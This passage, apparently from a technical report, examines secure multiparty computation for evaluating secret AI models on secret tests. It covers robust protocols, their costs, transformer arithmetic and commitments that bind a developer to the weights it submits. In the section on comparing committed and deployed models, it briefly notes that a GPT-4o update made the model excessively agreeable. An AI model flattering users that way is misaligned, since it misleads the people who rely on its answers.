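The two protocols that allow for a malicious party stop if they detect cheating, and the semi-honest one does not check for it. Dalskov and colleagues also designed a version of the four-party protocol that continues, but did not time it because its running time depends on what the cheater does. They calculate that if the institutes check for cheating only at the end, the total time is at most the sum of the times for the four-party protocol and the protocols that replace it. For the three-layer network, having to repeat everything with three parties would raise the time from 51 seconds to about 625. More frequent checks would preserve some of the finished work, but the rest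 would still run at the slower speed.

Several of these systems save time by postponing the comparison of duplicate messages and checking many of them together. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) showed that this makes Fantastic Four, SWIFT and two similar systems insecure as published, because a cheating party can use the delay to learn secrets before the honest parties abort. Brüggemann and Schneider told the maintainers before publishing, and MP-SPDZ and the other affected implementations they knew of now have fixes. Institutes that use one of these systems should check that they have the corrected version. MP-SPDZ also carries a warning against using it for critical work, since it is meant for comparing the performance of protocols.

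### When an honest party receives the weights

Some robust protocols guarantee an output by revealing the weights and questions to one institute if a dispute arises, which a developer might never accept. Suppose institute 1 announces that institutes 2 and 3 have sent it conflicting versions of the same message. Either one of those two lied or institute 1 invented the conflict, so if at most one institute is corrupt, institute 4 must be honest. The other three can send all their pieces to institute 4, which takes the majority version of each, rebuilds the weights and the questions, and computes the score in plain text.

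According to Dalskov and colleagues, SWIFT's four-party protocol works essentially like this, and its three-party protocol uses the same trick. The standard definition of security allows this because it limits only what the adversary learns, and the adversary does not control institute 4. In *Attaining GOD Beyond Honest Majority With Friends and Foes* (GOD stands for guaranteed output delivery), Hegde, Koti and colleagues object that relying on a trusted party in this way defeats the purpose of MPC.

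The objection seems right for an AI evaluation. The developer chose secret sharing so that no single institute would hold its weights, but this protocol lets one faulty server expose them to an honest institute. Institute 4 was also found to be honest only at that moment. An intruder could break into its server the next day and find a complete copy of the model. Dalskov and colleagues point out that the honest institute loses too, because it now has to protect sensitive data it never asked for.

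A stronger proposed guarantee is *private robustness*, in which the protocol always delivers a correct output but never instructs anyone to reveal an honest party's inputs. If two institutes are in conflict, the others arbitrarily exclude one of them, and the remaining three continue. Suppose they exclude institute 1 in the example with the pieces 35, 80, 12 and 95.

- Institute 2 holds 35, 12 and 95. It adds 35 and 95, which gives 29 modulo 101, and keeps 12 and 29.
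- Institute 3 holds 35, 80 and 95. It does the same addition and keeps 80 and 29.
- Institute 4 holds 35, 80 and 12. It deletes the 35 and keeps 80 and 12.

The three new pieces, 80, 12 and 29, add up to 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The institutes haven't exchanged any messages, and none can read the secret alone. They repeat the failed segment with a three-party protocol that also detects cheating.

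If the excluded institute was the honest one, the cheat is still taking part and may cause another error. If it does, the others will know who it is, because only one of the original pair is left. They then exclude it and finish with a two-party protocol for semi-honest parties. They can ask the institute they wrongly excluded to supply the multiplication triples, which speeds up this last stage.

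Private robustness depends on honest institutes deleting messages that the protocol did not ask for. A malicious institute could send its pieces of the weights to an honest one, which would then have enough to rebuild them. Dalskov and colleagues assume that honest parties do not store such messages, and leave a formal definition for future work. An institute that backs up all its network traffic would unintentionally break this assumption. Hegde and colleagues consider a stricter approach called "friends and foes" security, which protects secrets from honest parties as well as malicious ones, even if the malicious ones send them extra information.

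### A third party that can replace a cheat's share

If most of the institutes may be corrupt, no general protocol among them can guarantee an output, but an outsider can help. Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*. It has n servers, up to n − 2 of which may be malicious, and a third party that follows the rules and does not collude with any server. (The helper system in the previous section, by a different group, makes similar assumptions but guarantees only fairness.)

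The owner of a secret splits it into additive shares and encrypts each under a different key. Every server receives its own share and all the other shares in encrypted form, while the third party receives only the keys. The owner also publishes a commitment to each share. During the computation, the servers update the encrypted shares and the commitments to match.

Suppose five servers hold the shares 35, 80, 12, 64 and 31 of the secret 20, and server 5 announces a false value.

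1. Another server accuses it. The third party compares the announced value with the commitment and confirms that it is false.
2. The third party publishes server 5's key, and the other servers decrypt its share, 31.
3. Server 1 adds the 31 to its own 35 and continues with 66. The four remaining shares, 66, 80, 12 and 64, still add up to 222, or 20 modulo 101.

When a server cheats, the others open its share and continue without repeating any work. They can do this for up to three of five servers. Opening a fourth share would give the last server all five and let it read the secret, so the protocol aborts if a fourth server cheats.

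Counting only the servers, this beats the earlier inequality by a wide margin, since it takes all five to read the weights and four to block the result. But the third party has every key and each server has every encrypted share, so the third party and any one server can together read everything. They can also block the result if the server cheats and the third party refuses to publish its key. If nobody cheats, the servers can finish without the third party.

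Wang, Dani and colleagues tested a small neural network on three servers and found that recovering a cheat's share took 0.096 seconds. The recovery and the rest of the computation together took 0.211 seconds, slightly less than the 0.227 seconds for an honest run, because two servers work faster than three. These times are averages over large batches. Even when nobody cheats, the robust protocol is roughly 65 times slower than SPDZ, which aborts when it detects a cheat and took 0.0036 seconds for the same network.

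The network was specially designed to use only squaring in place of the usual nonlinear functions. In a second test, the servers computed a weighted sum of 30 measurements for each tumour in a breast cancer dataset, and the client did the remaining nonlinear step. The protocol was as accurate as an ordinary computation, at 88.33%, but sent 6.75 megabytes in total, about 22 times as much as the SPDZ-type protocols. The implementation does not support the comparisons and other nonlinear functions that a language model needs throughout.

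Wang, Dani and colleagues also assume that the client is honest, and in their tests one client owns both the model and the data. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator are separate clients who distrust each other. Either might prepare false shares or commitments, so the protocol would need further checks before they could use it.

Other tests of robust systems have also used small models. Suresh tested linear and logistic regression, neural networks and support vector machines. Dalskov and colleagues ran larger image classifiers, but only with the version of their protocol that aborts. These experiments don't show whether guaranteed output delivery is practical for a language model with a billion or more parameters.

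### Slow parties and long runs

An evaluation with thousands of questions may run for days, during which honest institutes will go offline because of power cuts and software updates. Each offline institute counts toward the t faulty parties the protocol can tolerate. If t is 2 and one institute is offline, the protocol can withstand only one cheating institute.

Most of the protocols described so far proceed in rounds and assume that every message between honest parties arrives within a known time, so the institutes have to set a deadline for each round. If the deadline is too short, they will expel honest institutes with slow connections, but if it is too long, a cheat can waste a lot of time without breaking any rule. Suppose that scoring a question takes 1,000 rounds with a deadline of ten seconds each. An institute that always answers at the last moment can make each question take almost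 three hours, and a test of 1,000 questions, scored one after another, take nearly four months. Guaranteed output delivery therefore does not ensure that a score arrives by a useful date, although scoring many questions in the same rounds would reduce the delay.

*Peeking Into the Future* points out that a party which has received all its messages for a round early must still wait for the round to end before it sends the next ones. Implementations often skip this wait to save time. A cheating party can then push some honest parties into the next round ahead of the others and see their new messages before sending its own for the current round, which the security proof did not allow for.

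*Asynchronous* protocols set no deadlines, so they work even if the network delays messages for an arbitrary time. But no one can tell a slow institute from one that has stopped on purpose. Since up to t institutes may never answer, the others have to continue after hearing from n − t institutes.

This lowers the number of cheats a protocol can withstand. Suppose the developer deposits its weights, and the institutes accept the deposit once n − t of them confirm they have valid shares. Up to t of those confirmations may come from corrupt institutes that later refuse to cooperate, so only n − 2t honest institutes are certain to have shares. Rebuilding a secret takes t + 1 shares, so n has to be at least 3t + 1. With five institutes and t = 2, the institutes would accept after three confirmations, and only one of the three might be honest. Five institutes can therefore withstand only one cheat,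 instead of two with deadlines and a broadcast channel. For perfect security, the limit falls from just under a third of the parties to just under a quarter.

When every party supplies an input, an asynchronous protocol also cannot wait for all of them, so it may have to replace up to t honest inputs with default values. A few missing answers would hardly change the average in a survey of a thousand hospitals, but an AI evaluation has only two inputs and cannot produce a score if the protocol leaves out the model.

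The institutes can avoid this by waiting until both the weights and the questions have been deposited, however long that takes, before starting an asynchronous computation on the shares they hold. A slow connection then cannot remove the model from the run.

### Replacing the institutes during a run

A long run also gives an intruder time to break into one institute after another. One response is a family of protocols called YOSO ("You Only Speak Once"), in which a committee of machines does one step, sends its messages and is replaced by a new committee. An intruder who can't predict the next committee doesn't know which machines to attack, and breaking into a machine that has already finished is useless. No machine has to stay online for the whole run either.

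Most YOSO protocols with guaranteed output delivery need an honest majority in many committees, which is a strong assumption when machines come and go. *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC* (Bhadauria, Chiang et al., Financial Cryptography 2026) reduces this requirement to a single committee, while the others each need only one honest member.

1. A first committee creates a public encryption key, for which no single machine has the matching decryption key, and proves that it followed the rules.
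2. The developer and the evaluator use the public key to encrypt the weights and the questions.
3. Further committees compute the score with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data. They hold no secrets, so one honest member can repeat their work and expose an error.
4. The committee with an honest majority decrypts the score and nothing else. The amount of work for each member does not depend on the size of the model.

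To settle a dispute in the third step, each machine publishes a short fingerprint of all its intermediate results instead of the whole calculation. If the two fingerprints differ, the committees compare fingerprints of the first half of the results, then of a quarter, and so on until they reach the first result on which the machines disagree. This takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion operations. Anyone can then check the operation that produced that result and see which machine was wrong.

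The last step needs an honest majority for the same reason that the inequality holds. Any rule that let an honest minority decrypt the score without the other parties' help would also let a corrupt majority decrypt the weights.

The five institutes in the example could serve as this last committee and leave the heavy computing to rented machines that they would hardly need to trust. However, the design has serious drawbacks. It relies on a public bulletin board that nobody can alter or shut down, and such a board, for example a blockchain, normally requires an honest majority among those who run it. Fully homomorphic encryption is also extremely slow for large models, and Bhadauria and colleagues compare costs by formula rather than by experiment. Finally, the encrypted weights would stay on the board for anyone to copy, so any three of the five institutes that kept their parts of the decryption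 key could together read the weights years after the evaluation.

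## Converting an evaluation for secure computation and estimating its cost

Secure computation is so much slower than ordinary computation that the developer and the evaluator should first decide what has to be secret. Anything that one of them can compute alone, or that both can compute in the open, takes almost no time by comparison.

Sometimes only the final metric needs data from both sides. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a company's diagnostic model was right about patients whose diagnoses are now known. The model can run as usual, and the protocol only has to compare the company's list of predictions with the hospital's list of diagnoses. Private Join and Compute, which Google released in 2019, finds the entries that two secret lists have in common and outputs their number, along with the sum of any values attached to them. An entry such as "patient 17, positive" matches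 only if both sides enter it, so the number of matches is the number of correct predictions. This method hides the diagnoses from the company but not the patients' scans, which the company must already have to make its predictions. The hospital also has to trust the company to enter the predictions that its model really made.

If the model's weights are public, only the test has to be secret. An evaluator with enough hardware can download the model and run it without any cryptography. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol for evaluators who lack the hardware. Two servers run the model for the evaluator without learning the queries. The protocol tolerates servers that cheat, as long as they do not collude, and the evaluator can check the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.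 Using Llama 2-70B this way requires 179 megabytes of storage on the evaluator's side, compared with 140 gigabytes to run it locally.

The running example, where the weights and the test are both secret, is the most resource-intensive case. Rajore and colleagues use EzPC, a Microsoft system that lets the two owners compute the results together. Rajore and colleagues note that EzPC's developers have also tested it for evaluating models in healthcare, and cite work on medical images.

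A fourth kind of computation measures the value of a dataset instead of the quality of a model. Before a developer pays for a hospital's records, it may want to know whether they would improve its model, but the hospital doesn't want to show the records before it is paid. In *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun propose estimating the records' value with MPC. Training the model on the records with MPC would be very slow, so they approximate, without retraining, how much the records would reduce the current model's errors.

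### What everyone can still see

Some facts about the model and the test stay public even when the weights and the questions are secret. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems for running transformers privately and found that the architecture, the dimensions of each layer and the length of the input usually remain visible. The number of questions and the amount of traffic can also reveal information. Some of the systems' designers model such leaks formally, some explicitly exclude them and some don't mention them.

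The evaluator can hide the length of a question by padding it with blank tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the parties have to process the padding as if it were text. If the average question has 60 tokens and the longest has 240, padding them all to 240 makes the computation at least four times as large. Padding each question to one of a few standard lengths takes less computation but reveals roughly how long the question is.

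A program also cannot take a different path depending on a secret, because the path would reveal the secret. If a secret bit determines which of two calculations is needed, the parties have to do both and then multiply by the bit to select one result. This is a problem for *mixture-of-experts* models, which save time by sending each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The parties must either reveal which subnetworks a question uses, which leaks information about the question, or run all of them and lose the time saved.

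### Turning a language model into whole-number arithmetic

Models compute with fractions, but shares are whole numbers, so the fractions must be converted. SIGMA, the system behind EzPC's language-model results, uses *fixed-point* numbers with 12 binary digits after the point (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024). It multiplies every fraction by 2¹², or 4,096, and rounds down, so 0.3 becomes 1,228 and 0.7 becomes 2,867.

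Multiplying these gives 3,520,676, which has been scaled by 4,096 twice. The parties therefore divide by 4,096 and round down again, which is called *truncation*. This gives 859, or about 0.2097, instead of the exact 0.21. Without truncation, three multiplications in a row would put 48 of each number's roughly 50 binary digits after the point.

Truncation is trivial for ordinary numbers but harder for masked ones. For example, suppose the parties work modulo 100 and want to drop the last digit of the secret 37 to get 3. A dealer has chosen the mask 68, so the parties see only 37 + 68 = 105, which is 5 modulo 100.

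1. Dropping the last digit of the masked number gives 0, and dropping the last digit of the mask gives 6. The difference is −6.
2. The masked number is smaller than the mask, which means that the sum went past 100. The parties add 10 to correct for this, which gives 4.
3. The last digit of the masked number, 5, is smaller than the last digit of the mask, 8, so the subtraction has to borrow. The parties subtract 1 and get 3.

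The parties mustn't learn whether either correction applies, because that would reveal information about the mask and therefore about the secret. They compute both corrections as shares, using the comparison keys described earlier for *SHARK*. *SHARK* applies the same approach to malicious parties.

SIGMA avoids one of the two comparisons if the secret is certain to be in the lower half of the range. In that case, the sum has passed 100 exactly when the masked number is below 50 and the mask is 50 or more. For 64-bit numbers, this shortcut and a more efficient method for the remaining comparison make the dealer's keys 17.5 times smaller than in earlier work and reduce computation by a factor of 30.

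CrypTen and many other systems skip the comparisons and have each party truncate its own share. This adds almost no overhead, but Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues cite a proof that it does not meet the standard definition of security. The speeds of these systems are therefore not a fair benchmark for a system that truncates securely.

A transformer applies functions between its matrix multiplications that are harder to compute on shares, such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In principle, the parties could look up GELU's value in a public table without revealing which entry they need. The dealer's keys give them shares of a list that has a 1 at the secret position and 0s everywhere else. They multiply each item in the list by the matching table entry and add up the results, which gives them shares of the right entry. But they have to go through the whole table for each lookup, and a table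 covering every 50-bit number would have about a quadrillion entries.

SIGMA needs only 256 table entries, because GELU is almost the same as ReLU except near 0. The parties compute ReLU with a comparison, then look up the difference between the two functions in the table and subtract it. The difference rounds to 0 for inputs below −4 or above 4, and it is the same for x and −x. For an input of 1, ReLU gives 1 and the table gives about 0.159, so the result is about 0.841. For −1, ReLU gives 0 and the table gives the same value, so the result is about −0.159.

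*Softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, takes more steps. For scores x₁ to xₖ, with m the largest of them, the i-th output is

e^(xᵢ − m) / (e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(xₖ − m)).

Finding m takes k − 1 comparisons. Subtracting it ensures that no exponent is positive. Since e⁻¹⁶ rounds to 0 in this number format, the parties can treat anything below −16 as −16. A single table for this range would still need 65,536 entries, so SIGMA splits the exponent into a coarse and a fine part, each with its own table of 256 entries. For e^(−2.53), the parties look up e^(−2.5), which is 0.082, and e^(−0.03), which is 0.970, and multiply them to get 0.080. Using two small tables instead of one large one reduces the computation by a factor of about 100. The parties look up the reciprocal of the sum in another table.

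Nonlinear functions such as GELU take up most of the time in secure computation, whereas matrix multiplications take up most of it in an ordinary transformer. SIGMA reports that a million GELUs took about 70 milliseconds on GPUs, of which 34 went to moving the dealer's keys into GPU memory, 20 to exchanging messages, and only 16 to computation.

The evaluator scores a slightly different model, as with the retrained image networks described earlier. With SIGMA the difference is small. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Llama2-7B gets 70.01% in SIGMA and 70.17% in ordinary computation, or about eight fewer correct answers out of 5,153. GPT-2 gets 33.28% in SIGMA and 32.46% in ordinary computation. These differences hardly matter unless a score is close to a pass mark. But Das and colleagues classify 14 of their 62 systems as modifying the model, and another 40 as approximating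 it. Before agreeing to a system, the evaluator could ask the developer to run the original and converted models on public questions and compare the answers one by one.

### Which tests fit

Multiple-choice questions suit secure computation. Suppose the model processes each question once and produces a score for each of the letters A to D. The parties find the highest score with three comparisons and record the choice as four secret bits, such as 0, 1, 0, 0 for B. The evaluator has entered the correct answer in the same form, such as 0, 0, 1, 0 for C. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products gives 0 because the answers differ. If the model had chosen C, the result would be 1. The parties add these results over all the questions and reveal only the total.

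They can leave out the last softmax, since it does not change which score is highest, but the softmaxes inside the model are still necessary. Limiting the choice to four letters also saves work, because finding the most likely of Llama 2's 32,000 possible tokens would take 31,999 comparisons.

Long answers are poorly suited to secure computation because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network. Das and colleagues report that PUMA, a three-party system, takes 164 seconds per additional token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens would take almost 14 hours. The parties also have to feed each secret token back into the model, and if they stop when the answer is complete, they reveal its length.

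A human grader would have to see the answer, which would probably reveal what the question was about. A second model could grade the answers inside the protocol, but running it on every answer would add computation.

The same problem affects multiple-choice tests of models that reason in writing before they answer. If such a model writes 2,000 tokens before choosing a letter, one question takes almost four days at PUMA's speed. The parties could make the model answer immediately, but that would remove one of its main strengths, and a safety evaluation could then badly underestimate what it can do.

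Tests of agents that use tools are very poorly suited to secure computation. In a test of hacking skill, for example, the model sends commands to a computer and uses the output to choose the next ones. An ordinary computer can't execute a command that exists only as shares, so the parties would have to simulate the computer inside the protocol or reveal the commands. The number of steps also depends on what the model finds. Even much simpler tools, such as document lookup, cause difficulties. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed private systems in which a model looks up documents before answering, and found no design that keeps the whole process confidential from query to answer.

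### A worked estimate for two parties

Rajore and colleagues timed EzPC on four public models and datasets. They ran each model normally on a machine with one H100 graphics processor, then with EzPC on two such machines connected at 24 gigabits per second. The table gives their reported times per item. The last three columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model and test | Items | Ordinary (seconds per item) | EzPC (seconds per item) | Slowdown | Whole test with EzPC | Traffic per item |
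|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet (images) | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.329 | 598 times | 55 minutes | 0.3 GB |
| BERT-Base on SST2 (text) | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 1.322 | 965 times | 40 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata on IndicXNLI (Indian languages) | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 12.157 | 1,461 times | 16.9 hours | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B on LAMBADA (text) | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 12.269 | 232 times | 17.6 hours | 38.6 GB |

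Llama2-7B has the smallest slowdown because its ordinary run was slow. With EzPC, Airavata, a model for Hindi, took almost exactly as long per item as Llama2-7B, although its ordinary run was six times faster. Seconds per item is therefore a better starting point than the slowdown for planning an evaluation.

The Llama2 test would take 17.6 hours with EzPC, compared with less than five minutes without secure computation. The longer time seems acceptable for an evaluation run a few times a year. The network traffic is a bigger obstacle, at 199 terabytes for the whole test. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second would take about 18 days, or about nine if the traffic is split evenly between the two directions and the line can carry 1 gigabit per second each way at once. The developer and the evaluator would therefore probably want to put their machines in the same data centre, which would give its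 operator a chance to stop the run.

Distance between the parties also causes delays that more bandwidth cannot remove. SIGMA finds the largest of k numbers in about 2 log₂ k rounds of messages, or 14 rounds for 100 numbers. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, each with a softmax that needs this step, so the step alone takes 448 rounds per pass. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to reach the other party, the parties wait about 18 seconds per pass for these messages. They can spread this delay over many questions by processing them in the same rounds, if they have enough memory.

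These figures apply only under several assumptions.

- Both parties are semi-honest. Protection against malicious ones adds further work.
- A trusted dealer supplies the keys, and colludes with neither party.
- The questions are short. Rajore and colleagues timed the language models on ten samples of 100 tokens each, and the parties process each question once.
- Everyone knows the architecture.

The dealer also has to send keys, which the table seems to leave out. According to Das and colleagues, SIGMA needs 255 gigabytes of keys for each query to a model with 7 billion parameters. Sending that much over Rajore and colleagues' network would take 85 seconds, so their figures of 12 seconds per item and 38.6 gigabytes of traffic can hardly include the keys. If every item needs a similar amount, the Llama2 test uses 1.3 petabytes of keys, which would take five days to send at 24 gigabits per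 second or fill about 65 disks of 20 terabytes. The dealer can deliver the keys before the evaluation starts, but a second test needs a new set.

One can estimate the time, traffic and keys another evaluation needs by multiplying the amounts per pass by the number of passes per question and the number of questions. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a model like Llama2-7B, this gives 3.4 hours, 39 terabytes of traffic and 255 terabytes of keys. If the model writes 50 tokens per answer and each takes as long as the first pass, the time rises to about a week. That is probably an overestimate, because a system that keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens doesn't have to process those tokens again.

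### What newer systems change

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) improves on SIGMA by handling all the difficult functions in the same way, instead of using a separate protocol for each as SIGMA does. It describes each function as a list of intervals with a simple polynomial for each interval. The parties can then compute any of these functions using the results of one batch of comparisons and one table lookup. On BERT and GPT-style models, FuseFSS runs 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, with 9% to 16% less traffic and keys that are 20% to 24% smaller.

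If the same gains applied to Llama2-7B, the LAMBADA test would take between 11.7 and 14.2 hours instead of 17.6, and the keys would still total about a petabyte. Ma and colleagues also assume a dealer and semi-honest parties. They treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, because they focus mainly on users who want to hide their prompts. Their method also works with secret weights, so a developer should check whether a reported time is for public or secret weights.

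Making the weights public can speed up an evaluation far more than switching to a better protocol. Gupta, Katz and Miers report that their protocol for open weights is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, even though it is designed for servers that may be malicious. The servers do no more work than in an ordinary run of the model. A developer that keeps its weights secret cannot use this protocol.

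Reported speeds are generally difficult to compare. In a survey titled *SoK*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce earlier systems' results and remeasured representative ones under the same conditions. Das and colleagues instead compared the published descriptions. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, only one pair had been tested under sufficiently similar conditions, because the developers of one system had reimplemented the other. In 1,422 pairs, the systems differed in the number of parties or in how the parties might misbehave. Das and colleagues also examined the main speedup that each paper claimed. Better cryptography contributed to the speedup in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as a simplified model or different hardware.

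Das and colleagues' labels involve some judgement. A language model's independent labels for the same papers matched theirs on 70% of the factual entries and about 60% of the explanations for speedups, though many of the differences arose because the model did not infer something. Even when Das and colleagues gave every paper the benefit of the doubt on missing information, only 93 pairs were comparable.

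The following table uses their figures for generating one token. The systems ran on different hardware and the figures don't all measure the same things, so the table allows only a rough comparison. The times for 70 billion parameters are projections.

| System | Parties and assumptions | Time at 7–13 billion parameters | Projected time at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer; excludes preparing and delivering keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes |
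| PUMA | Three parties; fast local network; excludes reading the prompt | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, no dealer; ordinary processors | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 queries at once | Homomorphic encryption; four graphics processors | 52 seconds per query | 8 minutes per query |
| NEXUS, one query | The same | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

NEXUS is interesting for evaluations because it is much more efficient when it handles many queries together. An evaluator has all its questions ready at the start, unlike a person chatting with a model, who has only one query at a time. At 52 seconds each, 1,000 questions would take about 14 hours and would not require a dealer or a petabyte of keys.

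Das and colleagues made the projections for SIGMA by fitting a curve to its results for models of different sizes. The size of the keys, for example, grows roughly in proportion to P^0.72, where P is the number of parameters. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters therefore multiplies it by about 3.4, from 419 gigabytes to 1.4 terabytes per query. Fitted to the smaller models alone, the curve predicted the time for the largest to within 8%. For systems with only one usable measurement, Das and colleagues had to assume how resource use grows with model size. Models of 70 billion parameters are more than five times as large as any that SIGMA has run, and could exceed a memory limit that the curve does not account for.

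If the projection is right, a test of 1,000 questions on a 70-billion-parameter model would be possible but unwieldy. The computation would take 32 hours, and sending the 1.4 petabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second line would take another two weeks.

The largest model that any audited system has run with conventional protection has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. One later system ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it, and another ran a mixture-of-experts model that has 16.4 billion parameters but uses about 2.8 billion for each token. The leading commercial models are far larger, and some public models have more than a trillion parameters. A developer could have a small model evaluated this way today, but probably not its flagship model.

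### The cost of adding parties

The fastest systems are designed for two parties, but the example has five institutes. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most MPC protocols for deep learning support at most four parties. CrypTen is more flexible, and its developers ran it with two to five.

In the Shamir-based method that Zhang and colleagues build on, every other party sends a masked result to one designated party after each multiplication, and the designated party combines the results and sends everyone a new share. With n parties, this takes 2(n − 1) messages, or 8 for five institutes, 20 for 11 and 124 for 63. A long sum of products needs only as many messages as one multiplication, which helps a great deal with matrix multiplication but not with the comparisons in GELU and softmax.

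Zhang and colleagues reduce the traffic by *packing* several secrets into one polynomial. Suppose five institutes want to store the secrets 7 and 2 modulo 11. They can use

f(x) = 7 + 6x + x²,

which is 7 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 10. The institutes' shares are the values at 1 to 5, namely 3, 1, 1, 3 and 7. Each institute holds one number for two secrets, so a message about this number does the work of two.

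Packing k secrets into one polynomial lowers the number of colluding parties that the scheme can withstand by k − 1. For five institutes and two packed secrets, this number falls from two to one, which the developer would probably not accept. A single institute still learns nothing, but two together can work out a relation between the secrets, so that knowing one would give them the other. With ordinary shares of the same degree, it takes three institutes to learn anything. Large groups can accept a larger reduction. If 63 parties pack 16 secrets into each polynomial, they can withstand 16 colluding parties instead of 31, and the 124 messages per multiplication fall to about eight per secret.

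In tests with 11 to 63 parties, the packed protocol sent up to 6.8 times less data than the earlier Shamir-based system and ran up to 1.8 times as fast overall. The smaller gain in speed suggests that data volume was only one of the factors limiting speed. The tests used image networks such as VGG16, which have no softmax between layers, so the results give little indication of how long a language model would take. The protocol also assumes that the parties are semi-honest and that a sufficiently large majority doesn't collude.

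The closest available starting point for the five institutes is probably PUMA, which needs no dealer. PUMA reports taking about five minutes to produce a first token with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 1,000 multiple-choice questions run one after another would take about three and a half days. But PUMA has three parties and assumes that they all follow the protocol, whereas the developer and the evaluator want five institutes to deliver a score even if two of them cheat. Two more institutes mean more messages, and the checks against cheating add to this, though perhaps not by much. The institutes should therefore plan for a week or more, and time a few public questions on the actual network before they sign a contract with a deadline.

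## Checking that the secret model and test set are the agreed ones

The protocol guarantees only that the institutes apply the agreed function to whatever weights and questions the owners supply, so a week of secure computing is wasted if the developer enters the wrong model. A developer could submit an unusually cautious version of its model to a safety test and sell a different one. An evaluator could submit questions with wrong answers marked as correct.

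Customers of AI services already face this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, which found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically fit the published weights. Some providers may have compressed the model to save money rather than replaced it, but their customers still did not get exactly the model they were promised.

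### Committing to the weights

The developer can tie itself to one model with a *commitment*, a value it hands over that fixes the weights without revealing them. To make one, the developer puts the weights and a long, secret random number through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so the developer can't swap in a different model later. The random number prevents anyone with a suspected copy of the weights from computing the fingerprint themselves to confirm that the copy is real.

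1. The developer publishes the commitment before the test, with a date and the name of the model.
2. It sends the institutes shares of the weights.
3. The institutes check inside the protocol that the shares match the commitment.
4. After the test, they sign a statement linking the score to the commitment.
5. Once the model is on sale, an auditor compares its answers with those of the committed model.

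The third step is difficult because an ordinary hash function scrambles individual bits many times over, which is very slow on shares. A faster method treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose there are three weights, 20, 3 and 7, and the modulus is 101. The polynomial is

p(x) = 20 + 3x + 7x².

Once the developer has made the commitment and sent the shares, the parties draw a random x, say 5. The institutes can compute shares of p(5) without exchanging messages, because x is public. They open the result, which is 210, or 8 modulo 101. The developer then proves, using a type of commitment designed for polynomials, that the committed polynomial also equals 8 at this point. If it had sent shares of 4 instead of 3, the institutes would have got 13. (A real check adds a random term so that the opened number reveals nothing about the weights.)

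Two different polynomials match at no more points than their degree. If the modulus is the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a developer that changed even one of a billion weights would therefore have at most about a 1 in 2 billion chance of escaping detection.

In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) built commitments into Arc, a framework for auditing models trained or run under MPC. Arc gives each customer a signed receipt for the training data, the model and the answer. If the customer later disputes the answer, the model's owner has to enter the same model into the audit. They report that Arc's check of inputs against the commitments is up to 10,000 times faster than approaches based on hashing or on commitments that allow arithmetic.

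Arc requires identifiable abort for audits, so that nobody can block one anonymously, but accepts ordinary security with abort for training and for answering questions. In the running example, the institutes can check the weights as soon as the developer deposits them. If the developer deposits the wrong weights, the evaluation is delayed, but nobody has used a question yet and everyone knows that the developer is responsible.

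The developer also has to commit to the right form of the weights, because the institutes compute with rounded whole numbers and rounding changes the fingerprint completely. The developer can commit to the rounded weights, or commit to the originals and prove that it rounded them by an agreed rule. If it had to retrain the model to suit the protocol, the commitment covers only the retrained copy.

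A commitment also can't show that its contents were genuine to begin with. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) raises this problem with Cerebro, an earlier system that checks whether the parties' data stayed the same throughout a computation.

### Comparing the committed model with the one on sale

A commitment fixes a set of weights, but customers choose a model by name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name refers to a whole service, including standing instructions, filters against misuse and the software that runs the model. Providers can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout.

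OpenAI attaches to its responses a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code, covering six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to tie a finding to one configuration, not even those with a fixed date. A developer could commit to its instructions and filters as well as its weights, but the institutes would then have to run the filters inside the protocol too.

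An auditor who can't see the weights has to compare the public service's answers with reference answers from the committed model. The institutes could provide these by running the deposited weights on a few harmless prompts. *One Token Is Enough* proposes a comparison that takes little compute and would suit them, based on how often a model gives each possible one-token answer to an everyday question. The institutes can compute these probabilities in one pass per question, while the auditor estimates them by asking the public service the same question many times. Publishing the probabilities would reveal a little about the weights.

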